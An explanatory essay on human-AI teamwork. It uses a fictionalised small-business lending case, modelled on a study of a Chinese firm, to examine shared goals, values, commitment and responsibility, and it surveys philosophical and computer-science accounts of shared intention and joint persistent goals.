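# Human-machine teamwork: shared goals, values, intentions and responsibility in mixed groups

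## What group work asks of its members

Human-machine teamwork is work that people and machines do together towards one goal, each depending on what the other does. The machines are now mostly AI systems, software that has learned from data to predict, recommend, write or act. Experiments range from medical diagnosis and airport security to video games. Researchers usually call the field human-AI teaming, and its definitions come from psychological work on teams of people, as Hughes and Habli point out in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026). These definitions can be hard to apply to AI because people in a team make agreements and take the blame for breaking them, and nobody has settled whether software can do either. A more neutral term is "mixed group", which means a group in which at least one person and at least one AI system contribute to the same task or decision. People disagree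 about whether a mixed group is also a team.

### The lending example

A loan officer and an AI system at a small-business lender might decide on applications together. A business owner applies through an app. The AI system analyzes the form, the applicant's borrowing history and thousands of other data points, then produces a report recommending approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The loan officer reads the report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officer may change any part of the recommendation, including whether to approve the loan, but must write down the reasons. A manager occasionally reviews the officer's work by counting the approved loans and how many of them defaulted.

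After a year, several refused applicants complain. They had borrowed elsewhere and repaid on time. An inquiry finds that the system had given owners with seasonal income scores that were too low. The officer had heard in the interviews why their income was uneven but let the refusals stand anyway, mostly during the busiest hours.

The working arrangement closely follows that of a real firm in Zhejiang, China, but the mistake and the inquiry are fiction. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the firm through 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The firm relied on officers alone until 2020 and on an AI system alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped the system from offsetting high risks with high rates, and partly because the firm wanted customers whose prospects do not show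 up well in data. The tired officer also has a basis in the study, which found that officers added less to loan profits at peak hours.

Data privacy rules forbid the firm to keep information about rejected applications, so the study covers only approved loans. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not harm their results, because officer and system agreed on nearly all the refusals and the study measures what officers add to the system's recommendations. That is reasonable for a question about profit, but it leaves a serious gap for anyone studying wrongful refusals, since the data exclude all refusals. The lender's accounts show defaults but not the good customers it turned away, so the manager in the example could have reviewed the records for years without finding the error.

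Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University, names both mistakes in the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). A Type I error is approving a borrower who later defaults, and a Type II error is rejecting a qualified one. Lu also says that an error can start in the model, in the person or in the interaction between them. All three contributed in the example, where the score was skewed, the officer was tired, and the report did not show the officer what had pulled the score down.

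### Goals, values and intentions

What would the officer and the system have needed in order to work as a group? The psychologist Michael Tomasello describes what people bring to joint work in an encyclopedia article, *Shared Intentionality* (2025). Each partner has the goal that they act together, and both know that they share it. Each has a role and fits it to the other's, and they tell each other things that help. Since either may be tempted to drop out, they often begin with a joint commitment ("Want to?" "Sure"), which entitles each to rebuke the other for not doing his or her part. From this one can draw five requirements for a group that decides together: a common goal, knowledge of each other's goals and values, intentions that fit together, commitment, and readiness to answer for the result. The last goes slightly beyond Tomasello's text, but a rebuke makes little sense unless the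 other party can answer it. (Philosophers disagree about which of these conditions make an intention a shared one.)

A goal is a state of affairs that a member works to bring about. The officer and the system both work towards sound loans, ones that borrowers repay and that earn the lender money, but the system does so only in a limited sense. The Zhejiang firm's developers trained their model to assess risk and maximise expected profit under the interest cap, and that training does not require the model to represent the officer as sharing its aim. According to *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), shared action needs a goal that both partners represent as jointly theirs and are jointly committed to pursuing. Two parties who happen to aim at the same thing do not meet this condition, even if one feels that the other is a teammate.

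Values are what a member gives weight to when goals conflict or when the goal leaves the choice open. The goal of sound loans leaves a great deal open, because it does not settle how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a default. A little arithmetic makes the point. Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay, D the weight that a member puts on a default and R the weight on a wrongful refusal. The expected cost of approving is (1 − p) × D, and the expected cost of refusing is p × R. Approval is then the better choice whenever

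p > D / (D + R).

Suppose the system's training makes a default count nine times as much as a wrongful refusal. The system will then recommend approval only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. An officer who considers a default three times as bad as a wrongful refusal will approve above 75%. If an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, the system will recommend refusal and the officer will favor approval, even though they have the same goal and agree on the facts.

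These numbers are made up, but the weights in a real system depend on its objective. A model that maximises profit counts a wrongful refusal as lost interest. It leaves out the harm to the applicant, which Lu stresses, unless a developer includes it.

A member's values are hard to infer from its decisions. At the Zhejiang firm, the officers approved 161,846 yuan on average where the AI system had recommended 126,947. They charged 14.51% interest where it had recommended 18.15%, and they gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay. Several things besides greater concern for the borrowers could explain these differences. The officers had learned things in the interviews that the system did not have. Chen and colleagues add that competing lenders may have pushed rates down, and that officers who lag behind their colleagues in approved loans have a reason to be lenient. A personnel policy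 can also change what officers give weight to, and in July 2024 the firm began to grade them explicitly on the quality of their loans as well.

This is why the members need to know each other's values as well as each other's goals. An officer who does not know about the nine-to-one weighting will read "refuse" as "this person will probably default", when the system actually estimates that the person will probably repay. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites older engineering work by Johnson and colleagues, which holds that people need to see what the machine is doing, anticipate its next step and steer it. Some evidence from lending suggests that seeing more helps. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), only some loan evaluators saw the algorithm's rationale. Lu told ASU News that those who saw it did not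 disagree with the algorithm much more often, but were better at choosing when to disagree.

An intention, unlike a wish, is a settled plan to act that persists and guides further planning. The officer may wish to be fair to seasonal businesses, and this becomes an intention once the officer has settled on asking every such applicant about the quiet months and arranges the interviews accordingly. Intentions fit together when each member can carry out its plan alongside the others'. In the example, they could have failed to fit if the developers had left seasonal income out of the model because officers would ask about it, while the officer assumed that the score already allowed for it. Each plan would have been sensible by itself, but nobody would have corrected for seasonal income. The plan on the machine's side belonged to the developers, since a model that returns a score has no plans.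 It is less clear whether an AI agent has plans of its own, because it is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps rather than only returning an answer.

### Commitment

Plans that fit together may stop fitting if either side is free to change its plan without telling the other. A joint commitment is an undertaking that several parties make together. None of them may drop it alone, and each is entitled to rebuke the others for breaking it. If the officer and a colleague agree to take a second look at every seasonal business and the colleague quietly stops, the officer is entitled to rebuke the colleague. If a software update makes the AI system stop flagging those cases, the officer can report a fault to the developers, but it is doubtful that the system has broken a commitment.

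In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents make this problem worse. People cannot be sure what an agent will do, because it revises its plan as it works. They cannot easily tell whether its fluent explanations rest on evidence. They also cannot count on its governing objectives to stay the same, because new model versions, altered instructions, added tools or stored memories can give the "same" agent a different policy, sometimes without the user noticing. Human colleagues change their minds too, but shared norms and accountability constrain them. The article is a commentary and does not measure how often agents drift, but it does explain why an agreement made with an agent on Monday is weaker evidence of what it will do on Friday than the same agreement with a human colleague.

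### Four senses of responsibility

Readiness to answer for the result depends on what "responsible" means, and the word has several meanings that are easily confused. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some people thought him insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, Hart's own list consists of role, cause, liability and capacity. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt this list to cases that involve AI systems. They leave out capacity, which they take for granted in people, and list moral responsibility separately.

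The broadest sense of responsibility is causing an outcome. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The low score, the officer's assent and the lender's rule that the officer's decision is final were together sufficient for a refusal. The other two conditions would not have been sufficient without the low score, so the AI system was a cause of the refusal. The officer was also a cause, because the officer's assent was necessary in the same way.

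The system's task was to assess risk, and the officer's was to check the assessment and decide. In this framework, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, while the officer has both. Porter and colleagues require that a task be clear and that the person given it be able to carry it out with the support available. It is questionable whether the officer can do so if the lender fills the day with half-hour interviews and expects fresh scrutiny in every one.

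Responsibility in the sense of deserving blame or praise requires more. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, must have been able to choose otherwise and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The officer heard a good explanation for the uneven income and had the power to overrule the system, so some blame seems fair. Blaming an officer who had seen only a score and heard nothing to cast doubt on it would be less fair. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be responsible in this sense because the systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Others reach the same conclusion by arguing that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. If the people involved do not meet the conditions either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility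 gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although no one qualifies.

Legal liability has its own rules. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so they cannot be liable, but the lender can be. The lender may even have to pay for a wrong its employee committed.

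So the lender's managers may owe the applicants an explanation beyond "the system caused it." Blame requires having caused the harm, and on this framework so does liability, but causing the harm is not enough for either.

### Kinds of mixed group

The lending system gives advice and the officer decides. Other mixed groups divide the work differently, and the five requirements are more demanding for some of them. An AI system may be an adviser whose opinion a person weighs. It may be a first drafter that supplies the whole product for a person to amend or approve. The Zhejiang system comes close to this, since it fills in the amount, rate and term. Or an AI system may be an agent with its own role.

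Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments, from papers published up to April 2025, by how the members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how they communicated. Five types came up at least three times.

| Type | Studies | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI system; the system recommends, then the person decides | A person estimates a house price, sees the system's figure and settles on a final one |
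| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles and shared leadership | An AI navigator flies simulated reconnaissance with a human pilot and photographer |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person and one AI system who need each other to finish; one leads | Partners in a cooking game each control some of the steps |
| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI system in the same role, with shared leadership | Two players pass the ball in a video game |
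| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more members in the same role, with shared leadership | Three or four people and an AI system agree on quiz answers |

The AI Assistant type includes both advisers and first drafters, while agents with their own role are spread over the other four types. People managed others in 20 studies, and AI systems did so in only 2. AI systems advised in 32 studies and people in 4. Researchers chose which arrangements to test, very often in games and simulations, so the counts don't measure how common each one is in working life in 2026. They do show how loosely the field uses the word "team". Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the system in an AI Assistant group is more than a tool. The usual definition requires teammates to have unique capabilities, and a strict reading of it would exclude 25 of the 54 studies.

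They also ask what it means to share a goal with an AI system, and the same question applies to the other four requirements. People disagree about whether a group that includes AI systems can meet them, especially when people and AI systems make a decision together. One view is that it can, because designers can specify what teamwork consists of and build it into machines. A more cautious view is that AI systems are limited partners, which can pursue goals and coordinate with people but cannot be morally responsible for what they do. A third is that AI systems are instruments, however capable, and that all the intentions and responsibility in the group belong to people. The fourth is that the mixed group is itself an agent, with its own aims and judgments, much as a company or a court may be.

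## What makes an intention shared

Whether an officer and an AI system can decide together depends partly on what deciding together requires of two people. Philosophers have debated this since the late 1980s, usually with simple examples, such as two people walking down Fifth Avenue in New York. They may be out for a walk together, or they may be strangers who have noticed each other and keep a polite distance. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, notes that an onlooker might see no difference between the two cases for a while.

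In an example from the philosopher John Searle, people sitting in a park run to a central shelter because it has started to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, concludes that the difference must lie in what the people intend, and perhaps in their other attitudes, since everything else is the same. The term "shared intention" refers to whatever in several agents makes them act together rather than merely side by side.

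Butterfill argues in the lecture notes *Joint Action* that people can each intend that "we" do something without sharing an intention. Two strangers on a plane happen to be standing so that between them they block the aisle. Each sees that the other isn't going to move, and each intends that the two of them go on blocking it. On another plane, two sisters block the aisle by tacit agreement, to annoy the drunken passengers behind them. All four intend that "we" block the aisle, but only the sisters are acting together. A loan officer and an AI system could both work towards sound loans, each using what the other does, and still be as unconnected as the strangers.

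### Plans that interlock

Michael Bratman of Stanford University starts from the way one person plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has to get a plane ticket, has a reason not to buy one to Paris instead, and can leave open how to get from the airport to the house. Such a plan is partial. Reason requires the planner to fill it in as time passes, to keep it consistent with other plans and not to reopen it without new information. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that shared intention can grow out of this ability once people's plans refer to each other in the right way. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if five conditions hold:

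1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together. ("Together" means only that both go, perhaps on the same plane, since the definition would otherwise be circular.)
2. Each intends that this happen partly because of the other's intention.
3. Each intends that they go by way of sub-plans that mesh, and that each respond to the other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will persist if, and only if, the other's does, other things being equal.
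5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The condition about the other's intention excludes a kidnapper who intends that "we" go to Boston and plans to put the other person in the trunk. Sub-plans mesh when it is possible to carry out all of them. If one house painter wants cheap paint and the other wants paint from a particular store, they can buy the cheapest paint at that store. If one insists on red and the other on blue, their sub-plans don't mesh.

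The condition about persistence is meant to explain how I can intend that *we* go, when I can intend only what I can settle and your part is up to you. Bratman argues that if your intention depends on mine, I can be fairly confident that you will do your part as long as I keep to the plan. Your intention may depend on mine for very ordinary reasons. Perhaps the trip is no fun alone, or we each need help with boarding, or we have exchanged promises.

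The 1993 version of the account required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the facts, knows that the others know them, and so on. The 2022 version requires only that each party can find out the relevant facts about the other from evidence.

The two travellers may have different reasons for going. Similarly, members of a mixed group can share an intention despite having different values, provided that their sub-plans mesh. The officer and the AI system in the earlier arithmetic valued a default and a wrongful refusal differently. This difference would usually cause no trouble, but their sub-plans would conflict over the applicant with an 80% chance of repaying.

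Bratman is writing about people, but his conditions do not mention feelings or duties. They concern only what a state does, which is to guide action, rule out options, persist, and respond to the other party. He also allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same functions. A software agent that stores plans of this kind therefore seems a possible candidate for sharing an intention, and computer scientists have developed formal theories along these lines, including joint persistent goals and the SharedPlans of Grosz and Kraus (1996). The lending system is not a candidate, because it produces a score whether or not the officer means to use it and holds no plan that would lapse if the officer lost interest.

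Butterfill doubts that the conditions are enough even for people. He describes a variant in which I intend that we do one thing and you intend that we do another, while our sub-plans mesh and everything is common knowledge. Our intentions interlock in the same way, but they are clearly not shared. An officer who wants good small businesses to grow and a system built to maximise profit could work together like this for months before reaching an application on which their aims diverged.

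### The right to complain

Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that any account based only on personal goals and intentions leaves out what the parties owe each other. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines Sue out walking alone when Jack starts walking beside her. Both would like this to continue, but they are not yet walking together, because each may suspect that the other wants to be alone. So Gilbert adds common knowledge of what both want. She even lets them tell each other, with both taking the words literally.

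Then Jack draws ahead. Sue may think him inconsiderate, or foolish given what he wants, but if they have only stated their goals, she has no right to call him back. If they were really walking together, she could say "You are going to have to slow down!", and both would understand that she was entitled to say it. Gilbert uses this to test accounts of walking together. An account fails if the parties could deny having such rights and obligations without casting doubt on whether its conditions were met.

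It would have been enough for Jack to ask Sue whether he could join her and for her to say that she would like some company. This exchange creates a joint commitment. Each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the other, and both become bound at the same moment, whereas people who exchange promises bind themselves separately. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, says that the parties are then committed to pursue the goal "as a body", meaning that their combined actions should resemble those of a single agent with that goal. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each can demand that the other keep to it because each helped to create it, and so helped to determine what both ought to do.

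Gilbert separates the group's goal from anyone's personal goal. For example, Marta and José are walking to the bank together, but Marta secretly intends to start a quarrel halfway and José intends to complain about his knee, each hoping they never arrive. On Gilbert's account, getting to the bank is still their collective goal. They do not meet Bratman's conditions, since neither intends that they get there. The case doesn't refute Bratman, because he claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and there may be other ways to act together.

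Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but denies that these obligations are part of what acting together is. He gives hard cases in which the joint activity is trivial, one party has coerced or deceived the other, or people commit torture together. In another case, the members of a string quartet have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together because each intends that they play the piece, listens to the others and adjusts.

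Gilbert answers the torture case by holding that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral ones. Torturers therefore have the standing to demand each other's help, although they should neither make such demands nor give in to them. The quartet is harder for her to explain. She allows people to set easy terms of exit, as when two acquaintances walk up Fifth Avenue "as long as that suits them both", and perhaps the players have done something similar. But they have refused every obligation, including the ones that hold while they play, and their music need not suffer. Bratman seems to explain better how people coordinate, but Gilbert better explains why the person left behind feels wronged and not merely surprised.

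An AI system can easily display a message accepting a shared task, but on Gilbert's account the message creates a joint commitment only if the system can be bound by what it has accepted and can owe it to the officer to do its part. If the officer complains and the developers use the complaint to retrain the model, the complaint has improved the system, but it counts as a rebuke only if the system owed the officer something. The lender cannot solve this by assigning the system to the team. Gilbert accepts that one member, such as a manager, may make commitments for the others, but only when the others have expressed their readiness to be committed in that way.

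### Thinking as "we"

Other philosophers look for the difference in the kind of thought that each member has. In the late 1980s the Finnish philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that a member of a group intends a joint action when the member intends to do his or her part, believes that the action is possible and that the others intend to do theirs, and believes that the others also think it is possible. Searle replied with a story about business school graduates who have all learned that the best way to help humanity is for each to pursue selfish interests. Each believes that the others will do so. The graduates meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions but aren't cooperating, though they would be if they had made a pact to help humanity by getting rich.

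Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, concludes that collective intention is primitive, meaning that "we intend" cannot be broken down into several "I intend"s, even with beliefs about the other people added. A football player's intention has the form "I am blocking the defensive end as part of our executing a pass play." The "our" matters because, if Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours, and each is merely taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing, they do not make the sauce together, even though it gets made. They cooperate when each stirs or pours as a way of carrying out what *we* are doing.

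Searle does not believe in group minds. He requires any theory of shared intention to fit the facts that society consists only of individuals and that what someone intends does not depend on whether he or she is right about the world. The second requirement implies that an officer could have a complete we-intention towards an AI system that has no intentions at all, just as a person could have one towards a hallucinated partner. The officer's real sense of working in a team would therefore not be evidence that the team existed.

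Ludwig accepts both requirements but not the idea that "we intend" is a primitive kind of attitude. He points out that no individual is identical to the group, so it is unclear what it means for each member to have an intention of the form "we intend". He proposes that each member has an ordinary intention with a special content, which can be described with the concepts people already use for individual action. If he is right, the "we" does not in itself create an extra obstacle for a machine.

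A different part of Searle's theory is an obstacle to AI agents having we-intentions. Ludwig describes a principle he shares with Searle, that a mental state must either be conscious or be a disposition to produce something conscious. According to *Speech acts and intentionality* (Lepore, 1998), Searle also holds that operations of the brain cause all mental phenomena, including collective intentions, and that the brain's structure realises them. On this theory, having stored states that guide its actions as a we-intention would is not enough for an AI agent. The agent would also have to be conscious, or at least capable of consciousness.

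Tuomela's later work emphasizes the member's reason for acting. An officer who asks every applicant about the quiet months to get a better grade acts for a private reason, which Tuomela calls acting in the I-mode. The same officer acts in the we-mode if they ask because the lending team has adopted this as its aim. Members acting in the we-mode are collectively committed to the aim, and each counts it as achieved only if it is achieved for all of them.

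An AI agent could store the team's aim and give it priority over its other instructions. It is less clear that this would be acting for a group reason, because group reasons are understood largely by contrast with private ones. The lending system has a single objective, chosen by the lender, and no interest of its own to set aside.

### What is best for us

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold locate the sharing one step earlier, in the reasoning that leads to the intention. They call it team reasoning, and the Hi-Lo game is the standard illustration. Suppose that the officer and a colleague each prepare half of a loan file and cannot talk beforehand. One works out the applicant's income and the other the costs. Both can work month by month or from yearly totals, and the halves are useless unless the methods match. Monthly figures lead to a better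 decision. With made-up payoffs, the officer's first, the game looks like this:

| | Colleague works monthly | Colleague works yearly |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer works monthly** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Officer works yearly** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both should obviously work monthly, but it is surprisingly difficult to derive this from ordinary game theory, in which each player asks "What should I do, given what the other will do?" Let q be the probability that the colleague works monthly. The officer can then expect 3q from working monthly and 1 − q from working yearly, so monthly is better whenever

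3q > 1 − q, that is, q > 1/4.

The officer needs a value for q, which depends on what the colleague expects the officer to do, which in turn depends on what the colleague thinks the officer expects, and so on indefinitely. If each is sure that the other will work yearly, working yearly is the best reply for both. Monthly-monthly and yearly-yearly are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone, so this reasoning does not rule out the worse one.

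A team reasoner asks "What should *we* do?" The officer compares the four cells, sees that 3, 3 is best for the two of them, and does the officer's part. A colleague who reasons the same way will do the other part. Neither has to predict what the other will predict, although relying on this would be unwise with a colleague who isn't a team reasoner.

The approach may also help explain behavior in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard theory predicts that rational, self-interested players will betray. Gold and Sugden note that between 40 and 50 percent of participants in experiments cooperate. Team reasoning would explain this, but so would kindness toward the other player.

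Elisabeth Pacherie, a philosopher of action, has built an account of shared intention on Bacharach's work. As Butterfill and Sebanz summarise it in *Joint Action* (2011), two people share an intention when each thinks of themselves as a member of a team made up of both, reasons that an action is best for the team, and therefore intends to do their part. The account doesn't require common knowledge, so two people could share an intention without knowing it, and perhaps even while believing that they don't.

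Butterfill and Sebanz also report two problem cases. In the first, much committee work would turn out the same if one member stayed at home, so reasoning about what is best for the committee may not give any particular member a reason to come. In the second, Stan and Ollie have bought a piano. Ollie is convinced that they should have it delivered, but he gives in to his stubborn friend and they carry it home. The philosopher who devised this example used it for a puzzle about rational intention, but it is also a problem for Pacherie's account, because Ollie carries the piano with Stan without believing that this is best for the team.

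In Hi-Lo, both players get the same payoff in every cell of the table, so a program can quickly find the best one. The lending example is harder because the officer and the lending system weigh a default differently and would therefore assign different payoffs for the applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. "What is best for us?" has no answer until someone, presumably the lender, decides which weights the team should use.

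### Joint action in small children

Several of these accounts seem too demanding for some people who clearly do things together. A two-year-old can roll a ball back and forth with a parent, but it is hard to believe that the child intends the game to happen through the parent's intention and sub-plans that mesh. Butterfill sharpens the objection with three claims that cannot all be true: joint action helps children to develop an understanding of other minds, all joint action involves shared intention, and one function of shared intention is to coordinate people's plans. If the last two are right, children must understand a good deal about other people's plans before they can act jointly, so joint action could hardly be how they come to understand minds.

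The experiments he cites have mixed results. In a study by Warneken and Tomasello, 14-month-olds could stand in the right place and take an object out of a cylinder that an adult had pushed up for them. When it was their turn to push up the cylinder and hold it, they kept dropping it just as the adult reached for the object. But when a partner stopped, they did try to get the partner to join in again. Paulus and colleagues found that three- and five-year-olds planned ahead when they worked an apparatus alone, but did not take a partner's actions into account when they planned. Seven-year-olds did, and adults did from the first trial. Using a different task, Warneken and colleagues found that five-year-olds were already quite good at anticipating a partner.

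Tomasello is more impressed by what children can do. He regards shared intentionality as the root of human cooperation and divides it into two kinds. In joint intentionality, particular people work together and attend to the same things, each from their own perspective. In collective intentionality, strangers can cooperate because they belong to a group with common conventions and norms, as two employees of a lender might on their first day together. A full member of such a group must follow its norms and make sure that others do too. An AI system that applies the lending rules follows the norms, but it checks that the officer follows them only if someone has set it to do so.

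Tomasello believes that only humans have these abilities. Other researchers dispute this, and argue that chimpanzees and orangutans may make joint commitments too.

Bratman has two replies to the objection about children. The complicated contents of the intentions may be only tacit, so that people think simply "we're doing this" but are disposed to notice and adjust when they get in each other's way. And since his conditions are meant to be only sufficient, children may act jointly by some other mechanism. This second reply protects the theory but leaves children's joint action unexplained. Asarnow tries to explain joint action by agents who have beliefs, desires and some grasp of other minds but do not make plans. He argues that they can share agency as fully as planners can, except that their joint activities do not extend over long periods.

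Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, begin with a much simpler case, an imaginary creature called Alphonso who can tell what goal an action is directed to but has no idea that others have beliefs or intentions. Alphonso finds one of his kin pushing at a boulder that blocks their path and joins in. At first both push as hard as they can and the boulder hardly moves, but they gradually fall into a rhythm and shift it. In this account, a goal is an outcome to which actions are directed, not something in the mind. Moving the boulder is a joint goal because their pushes are coordinated in a way that makes this outcome more likely, even though neither creature thinks of the goal as "ours".

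When there are several options, such as two fruit trees that nobody can harvest alone, Alphonso picks one and starts as if help were coming. The others see which tree he chose, so they are more likely to choose it too. If nobody comes, he tries something else. Starting alone would be reckless with a dangerous pig, because he could get hurt. People would rely on common knowledge that everyone has noticed the pig, but Alphonso relies on substitutes: the pig is so loud that everyone nearby must have heard it, or he can see that another creature has a clear line of sight to both him and the pig. These substitutes work often enough to be useful, but they fail when two equally noisy pigs turn up and nothing singles one out.

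Accounts like this are the easiest for machines to satisfy, and the view of AI systems as limited partners draws on them. The officer and the lending system may have had a joint goal in this thin sense during quiet hours, when the interviews made up for mistakes in the scores and so made good loans more likely. At peak hours the officer let the scores stand, and the coordination broke down. But even when the coordination works, moving a boulder is a poor model for refusing a loan, because the creatures never have to decide which of two outcomes matters more and don't owe anyone an explanation.

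### The officer and the AI system under each account

The table below separates three things that a condition may require. A functional state, such as a stored plan that guides later choices, is identified by what it does. Consciousness means that there is something it is like to be the system. Moral standing here means being able to owe something to others and be owed something by them. Most of these philosophers wrote about people, so the entries for machines are inferences from their conditions. Several rows also depend on whether one accepts Searle's principle that mental states depend on consciousness. Anyone who does will require consciousness wherever an account uses the word "intends".

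| Account | Functional states are enough for | Consciousness | Moral standing | The officer and the lending system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman: interlocking plans | All five conditions, if a plan that does the right work counts as an intention | Not required by the conditions themselves | Not required; obligations are common but separable | No shared intention, because the system has no plan that depends on the officer's; an AI agent might have one |
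| Gilbert: joint commitment | Displaying readiness and acting in line with the goal | Left open | Required for owing one's part and for rebuking, though Gilbert denies that the obligation is a moral one | No joint commitment; the officer can report a fault but has nobody on the machine's side to rebuke |
| Searle: the we-intention | Doing one's part, but not intending it | Required, at least as a capacity | Not required | The officer may have a we-intention; the system has none |
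| Tuomela: acting for a group reason | Storing the group's aim and giving it priority | Depends on what having a reason involves | Required if collective commitment means answering to the other members | The officer can act for the team's reason; the system has only the objective that the lender gave it |
| Bacharach, Gold and Sugden: team reasoning | Comparing joint options and choosing one's part of the best | Required only if thinking of oneself as a member involves it | Not required | The system scores applicants and does not compare joint options; a program could, once the lender had fixed the weights |
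| Butterfill and Pacherie: minimal joint action | Everything | Not required | Not required | A joint goal in a thin sense, as long as the officer's interviews and the scores correct each other |

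## The view that teamwork can be specified and built into machines

Computer scientists took up joint action because they wanted programs that could work in groups, and to build them they had to write down what group work requires. One influential answer is that teamwork is a pattern of commitments and messages. A member keeps to the goal under some conditions, gives it up under others, and tells the rest of the group when those conditions change. On this view, a machine that follows the pattern is a team member in the sense that matters for the work, even if it lacks other qualities.

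Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and follow the same signs, but nobody would call them a team. Drivers in a convoy have decided to go somewhere together. They have to signal, wait and watch each other, but Cohen and Levesque argue that this effort lets them share the work in a way that can withstand certain failures and misunderstandings.

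### The joint persistent goal

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how a convoy can break up when the drivers lack the right commitments. Driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do this as long as the other does, and both know it. Then A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives. A rational agent drops a goal it believes is impossible, so A speeds away, and nothing in the arrangement obliges him to tell B. The convoy can break up even if neither driver makes such a discovery, because each may think the other has. If A takes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way.

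Levesque and colleagues start their solution by defining a persistent goal for a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and continues to want this until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q, its reason for pursuing p, no longer holds.

This definition can't be extended to two agents just by replacing "believes" with "mutually believe". (Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that it can be mistaken.) The new definition would require both agents to want p until they mutually believed that the goal was over. If A alone discovers that p is impossible, A has to give up the goal before B has heard anything. That violates the requirement, so by this definition they never had a joint goal in the first place. Letting the goal lapse as soon as mutual belief fails would be no better, since any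 uncertainty about the other party would then dissolve the agreement.

The solution is to let the members assume a little less about each other. A member has p as a *weak goal* if one of these is true:

- The member does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- The member believes that p is true, and wants this to become mutual belief.
- The member believes that p can never be true, and wants this to become mutual belief.

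Two agents then have a *joint persistent goal* if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each wants p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, and this continues until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

With MB for mutual belief, ◇p for "p at some point" and □¬p for "never p", this is

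MB(¬p) ∧ MB(both want ◇p) ∧ (MB(both have p as a weak goal) UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)]).

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* sets out a later version that adds a case to the weak goal. A member who privately learns that q is false, and that the goal is therefore pointless, must also make this known.

If A discovers that the goal is impossible, the joint commitment ends at once, because A no longer pursues the goal. But A remains committed to letting B know until B does. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually specify something that one party can deliver and show to the other. A contract that required someone merely to think about something would be strange.

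The definition also requires B to keep going while B only suspects that A has given up. B can count on A to tell B if the goal is hopeless, and few joint projects would survive if everyone quit at the first suspicion.

Two parties have a *joint intention* when they have a joint persistent goal to have performed an action together while mutually believing, throughout, that they were performing it. The need for mutual belief is why people say "ready" before they lift a piano and "uh-huh" while someone is explaining something. A joint intention does not commit either party to act regardless of what the other does. Someone has no reason to lift one end of a piano if the other end is not going to move.

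### Out-of-date records

The lending system in the main example only returns a score, so it has no goals to persist in. Suppose the lender replaces it with an AI agent that spends several days collecting an applicant's records and preparing the file, while the officer conducts the interview. The agent and the officer have a joint goal, p, to decide the application by Friday using current records. Their reason for pursuing it, q, is that the applicant still wants the loan.

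On Wednesday, the agent finds that one source of credit records stopped updating months ago. The file shows a large debt that the applicant may have since repaid.

If fresh records can arrive by Thursday, the goal is still achievable, so the agent should order them and carry on. The definition does not require it to tell the officer anything. If the records can't arrive before the following week, the goal is impossible. The agent drops it and takes on a new goal of making sure both parties know that a Friday decision on current records is impossible. A note in the file is not enough if the officer never opens the file, so the agent has to keep trying until the officer acknowledges the message. If the applicant withdraws instead, whichever of them learns of it first has to tell the other.

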